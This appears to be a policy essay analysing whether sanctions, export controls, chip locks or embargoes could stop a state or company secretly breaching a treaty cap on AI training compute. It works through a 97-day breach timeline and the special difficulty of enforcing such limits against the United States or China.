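Freezing a leader's foreign bank account can stop a training run only if the leader minds the loss enough to order a halt. The run itself doesn't depend on that money. The owner has already paid for the chips, and the government can pay the local utility and engineers in its own currency.

Cutting off payments for chips and services affects the project more directly, but it mostly limits the project's growth. Suppose a government has 30,000 chips and wants 100,000. At the H100 price, the other 70,000 cost about $2.2 billion. If sanctions force it to buy from smugglers who charge 50 percent more, the same money buys fewer than 47,000, and the cluster ends up about a quarter smaller than planned. Sanctions could also deny the government replacement parts, technical support, and computing time rented from foreign data centres, which would slow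 a run that needs them but might not slow a well-stocked one.

Limiting the number of chips also becomes less useful over time if researchers keep finding ways to do more with each one. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, after a year the same cluster could train a model that had previously needed three times as many chips. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by banning the research that produces these gains, but a government that breaks the training limit has no obvious reason to respect the research ban.

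American export controls are the closest thing to such a measure today, although they are a standing policy, not a penalty for a breach. The best Nvidia chip China can buy is the second-tier H200, and it needs a licence to do so. On 16 November the United States tightened the rules to keep Chinese firms from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. It now requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is an American company, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

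These controls could weaken a later penalty. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, though he thought its industry was many years behind. If China succeeds, cutting off American chips will harm it less. And a sender that already withholds its best chips from a country cannot threaten to withhold them if that country later breaches an agreement.

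### A breach, day by day

Suppose a state has signed the MIRI draft and then secretly starts a training run of 10^26 operations, 100 times the draft's ceiling. It uses 30,000 H100s, which cost a little over $900 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the cluster performs just over 10^24 a day. The run passes the ceiling before the first day is over and finishes on day 97.

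The deadlines for the explanation and for site access come from the draft. The other dates are invented and fairly generous to the enforcers.

| Day | Event | Share of training done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run starts and passes the ceiling | 1% |
| 20 | Another party notices the site's power use and complains | 21% |
| 25 | The five days for an explanation end with a denial | 26% |
| 30 | The council agrees on an inspection | 31% |
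| 31 | Inspectors enter the site | 32% |
| 40 | The council finds a violation and calls for sanctions | 41% |
| 47 | The main financial centres have listed the targets | 49% |
| 97 | The run ends | 100% |

The sanctions have seven weeks to work. About 13 in 100 past sanctions of all kinds succeeded within their first year. If those successes were spread evenly over the year, fewer than two in 100 sanctions would have succeeded in the first seven weeks. The successes may well cluster towards the start, but the figures also include modest disputes between friendly countries, which are probably easier to settle than a dispute over a secret AI project.

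Individual cases were slower still. The United States took 20 months after Haiti's coup to issue its first sanctions list, and Libya held out for seven years. The quickest hopeful example was Iran's interim nuclear deal, which came five months after the US Treasury listed the Supreme Leader's companies, though broader sanctions were also putting pressure on Iran. Five months after day 47 is about day 200, more than three months after the illegal model is finished.

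Faster procedures would help only a little. Scher and colleagues give governments five days for clarification, half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and suggest that even five may be too many. If every financial centre listed its targets on day 26, as soon as the explanation failed, the sanctions would have ten weeks instead of seven. But that would mean skipping the inspection and freezing people's property before anyone had checked the accusation.

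Governments would have more time if they acted while the violator was still building. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12 months. A violator also has to order chips before it can install them. Under the draft, a hidden cluster is a violation once it exceeds 16 H100s, so governments wouldn't have to wait for training to start. But an unfinished data centre full of servers is weaker evidence of an illegal project than a running one, because it could be meant for permitted work.

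Leaving the treaty openly would give the others longer to respond. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and makes the departing state give up its large clusters. Finke recommends four months, mainly so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. The longer period is clearly better for sanctions, since even an interim deal with Iran took more than four months to get.

### After the model exists

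Once training ends, the sender has to decide what to demand. It could demand that the violator delete the model, but Barnett argues that nobody may be able to verify the deletion. The files are easy to copy, and the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

This would recreate the problem the Security Council had with Iraq, whose disarmament it never certified. It would be better to demand something inspectors can check. The draft ends its Protective Actions when the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys the illegal cluster, and sanctions could end on the same terms. Losing the cluster would prevent the violator's next large training run, but not its use of the finished model, since a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

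Sanctions that arrive too late to stop a training run may still discourage a government from starting one. A government planning a 97-day project must consider the years of sanctions that could follow, and threats of sanctions have tended to work better than the sanctions themselves. This deterrent effect is the best argument for including sanctions in a treaty. Deterrence is weaker for the most dangerous systems, because a government that expects its model to bring military dominance may also expect to bargain the sanctions away once it has the model. It works better against a government that wants a commercial advantage and needs foreign customers to profit from it.

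Some proposals would act on the chips instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking a violator's licence to compute or having its chips deactivate themselves, along with trade restrictions. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which new chips would need regular approval from several countries to keep working. This could stop a training run faster than any sanction on a bank account. If approvals lasted two weeks and the other countries stopped renewing them on day 25, the run would end by day 39, with about 40 percent of the training done.

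But nobody has installed such locks on the world's chips, and existing chips would need them too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware probably has security flaws that would let owners get around remote controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of these technical methods, does not cover the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. These problems may be harder to solve, since every member would be giving rivals the power to switch off data centres that its hospitals and banks might also use.

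### If the violator is the United States or China

The treaty's procedure is weakest against the two countries that matter most. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Both also have a veto in the UN Security Council. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each run its own verification programme, with access to everything the treaty's inspectors learn. Each could therefore detect the other's violations but not get the council to act on them.

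Sanctions imposed outside the council would do considerable harm to the country imposing them. In November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the latest chip rules alone. China can restrict rare earths, and it had only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two countries had extended their trade truce only to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Freezing Chinese officials' assets over an AI breach would probably end such a truce.

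If the United States is the violator, other countries can make little use of the usual financial sanctions, because no other government can threaten American banks the way Washington threatens foreign ones. China could still freeze American companies' factories and bank balances in China, but this would punish firms that had nothing to do with the breach and that might otherwise lobby Washington for good relations.

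Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China discovered an American violation, it would have to choose between sanctions that might take years and restarting its own programme at once. Restarting is the obvious choice, and Katzke and Futerman's argument relies on both sides knowing this, since fear of a renewed race deters each from cheating. The real penalty for a breach between these two countries is therefore probably the end of the agreement, which is a heavy penalty but also the outcome the agreement exists to prevent.

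Smaller states are more realistic targets. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to manage a few uncooperative ones, as long as they didn't hold too many chips. With the United States and China on the same side, such a state would find it hard to get banking services or advanced chips anywhere. Iran and North Korea never faced such isolation for long, because China kept trading with both. But this pressure depends on the two powers staying united after the first breach, and the history of the panel monitoring UN sanctions on North Korea shows how quickly a permanent member can change sides.

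### Stockpiles, secrets and private firms

A government that expects a ban may buy its chips first. Barnett lists stockpiling among the ways states could lose the ability to restrain AI, and stockpiling would also make payment sanctions nearly useless in the short run. The violator in the timed example already owned all 30,000 chips and did not need to buy anything for 97 days. An agreement that took two years to negotiate would give everyone two years to stockpile. Negotiators could reduce the problem by tracking chip sales before the limits take effect. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, which makes sales easier to track.

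If the evidence of a run came from a spy satellite or an engineer on the site, publishing it could show the violator how to hide the next run or whom to arrest. European courts allow secret evidence to be shown only to judges, which might protect a freeze there, but other governments would still have to believe the accusation before joining in. Many would remember that Iraq turned out not to have the weapons it was accused of having before the 2003 invasion.

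The draft makes this harder for informants in the two leading countries. It allows a whistleblower's identity to be revealed only when strictly necessary, but it also requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. An engineer in Beijing who reported a Chinese violation would have to trust that the confidentiality rule overrode the sharing rule, or use the draft's anonymous channel and risk not being believed.

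Finally, a company might break the limit without its government's knowledge. The draft makes each state responsible for preventing violations by anyone in its jurisdiction and requires it to punish banned research at home. If a company in one country had an employee in a second who operated chips in a third, each of the three governments would have a duty to stop the part in its own jurisdiction.

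The five-day period is useful here because it shows how the government responds. On day 25 it can deny everything, or it can send police to the data centre and cut the power. If it cuts the power, the run ends with about a quarter of the training done, and there is no reason to sanction the state. The company is also a good target for an asset freeze, since it probably has foreign customers and no state funds behind it. If the government stalls, other countries can reasonably treat the breach as the government's own. Governments that secretly use private firms will claim ignorance, so sanctioning countries should judge them by how quickly they shut the site down, not by what they say they knew.

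### Would the danger justify an embargo?

Some people would respond to all these difficulties by making the penalty much broader. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. The hardship an embargo causes looks small compared with that risk, and a government that took the figure seriously might feel obliged to use every kind of pressure available.

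The comparison leaves out how likely the embargo is to work. Suppose that one country's breach adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and that a full embargo is 2 percentage points more likely to stop the breach than narrower measures are. With 8 billion people alive, the embargo would save 1.6 million lives on average, which would outweigh 100,000 civilian deaths. But it would lower the risk of extinction by only 0.02 percentage points. The embargo could also lead the country to expel its inspectors, or make a war slightly more likely. If either added 0.02 points to the risk, it would cancel the benefit, and the embargo would still have caused the civilian deaths.

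All these numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones to within a factor of ten. High stakes make small effects in both directions matter more, including the ways an embargo could backfire, so without better estimates, high stakes don't settle the question in favour of an embargo.

There are also specific reasons to doubt that hardship would stop an AI project. The 30,000 chips in the example cost less than a tenth of the $10.2 billion that investigators think Saddam Hussein's government collected illicitly under the Oil-for-Food programme. A government under embargo will find money for something it considers vital, as North Korea did for its nuclear weapons. If the breach lasts 97 days, most of the suffering would come after training had ended.

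The case for an embargo is stronger against a state that keeps building clusters for years. Losing its oil income would reduce what it could spend on chips, much as the UN's control of Iraq's oil money probably limited what Iraq could spend on weapons. But other countries could get much of the same effect by refusing to sell it chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign computing time, and by blocking payments for them. These measures wouldn't directly restrict families' food, though they would still cause some harm when overcautious banks refuse legitimate payments.

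The MIRI draft offers civilians less protection from an embargo than from an airstrike. Protective Actions, such as airstrikes, must be necessary and proportionate, and governments must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical". The council reviews each action afterwards, and in the version published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book on the same danger, it also reports to a conference of all the parties. But the draft treats sanctions as a step before Protective Actions, so none of these rules clearly applies to them. The UN's standing exemption for humanitarian aid might not apply to them either. Negotiators would need to add to the treaty an exemption for food, medicine and aid, and a way for banks to confirm quickly that a payment is legal.
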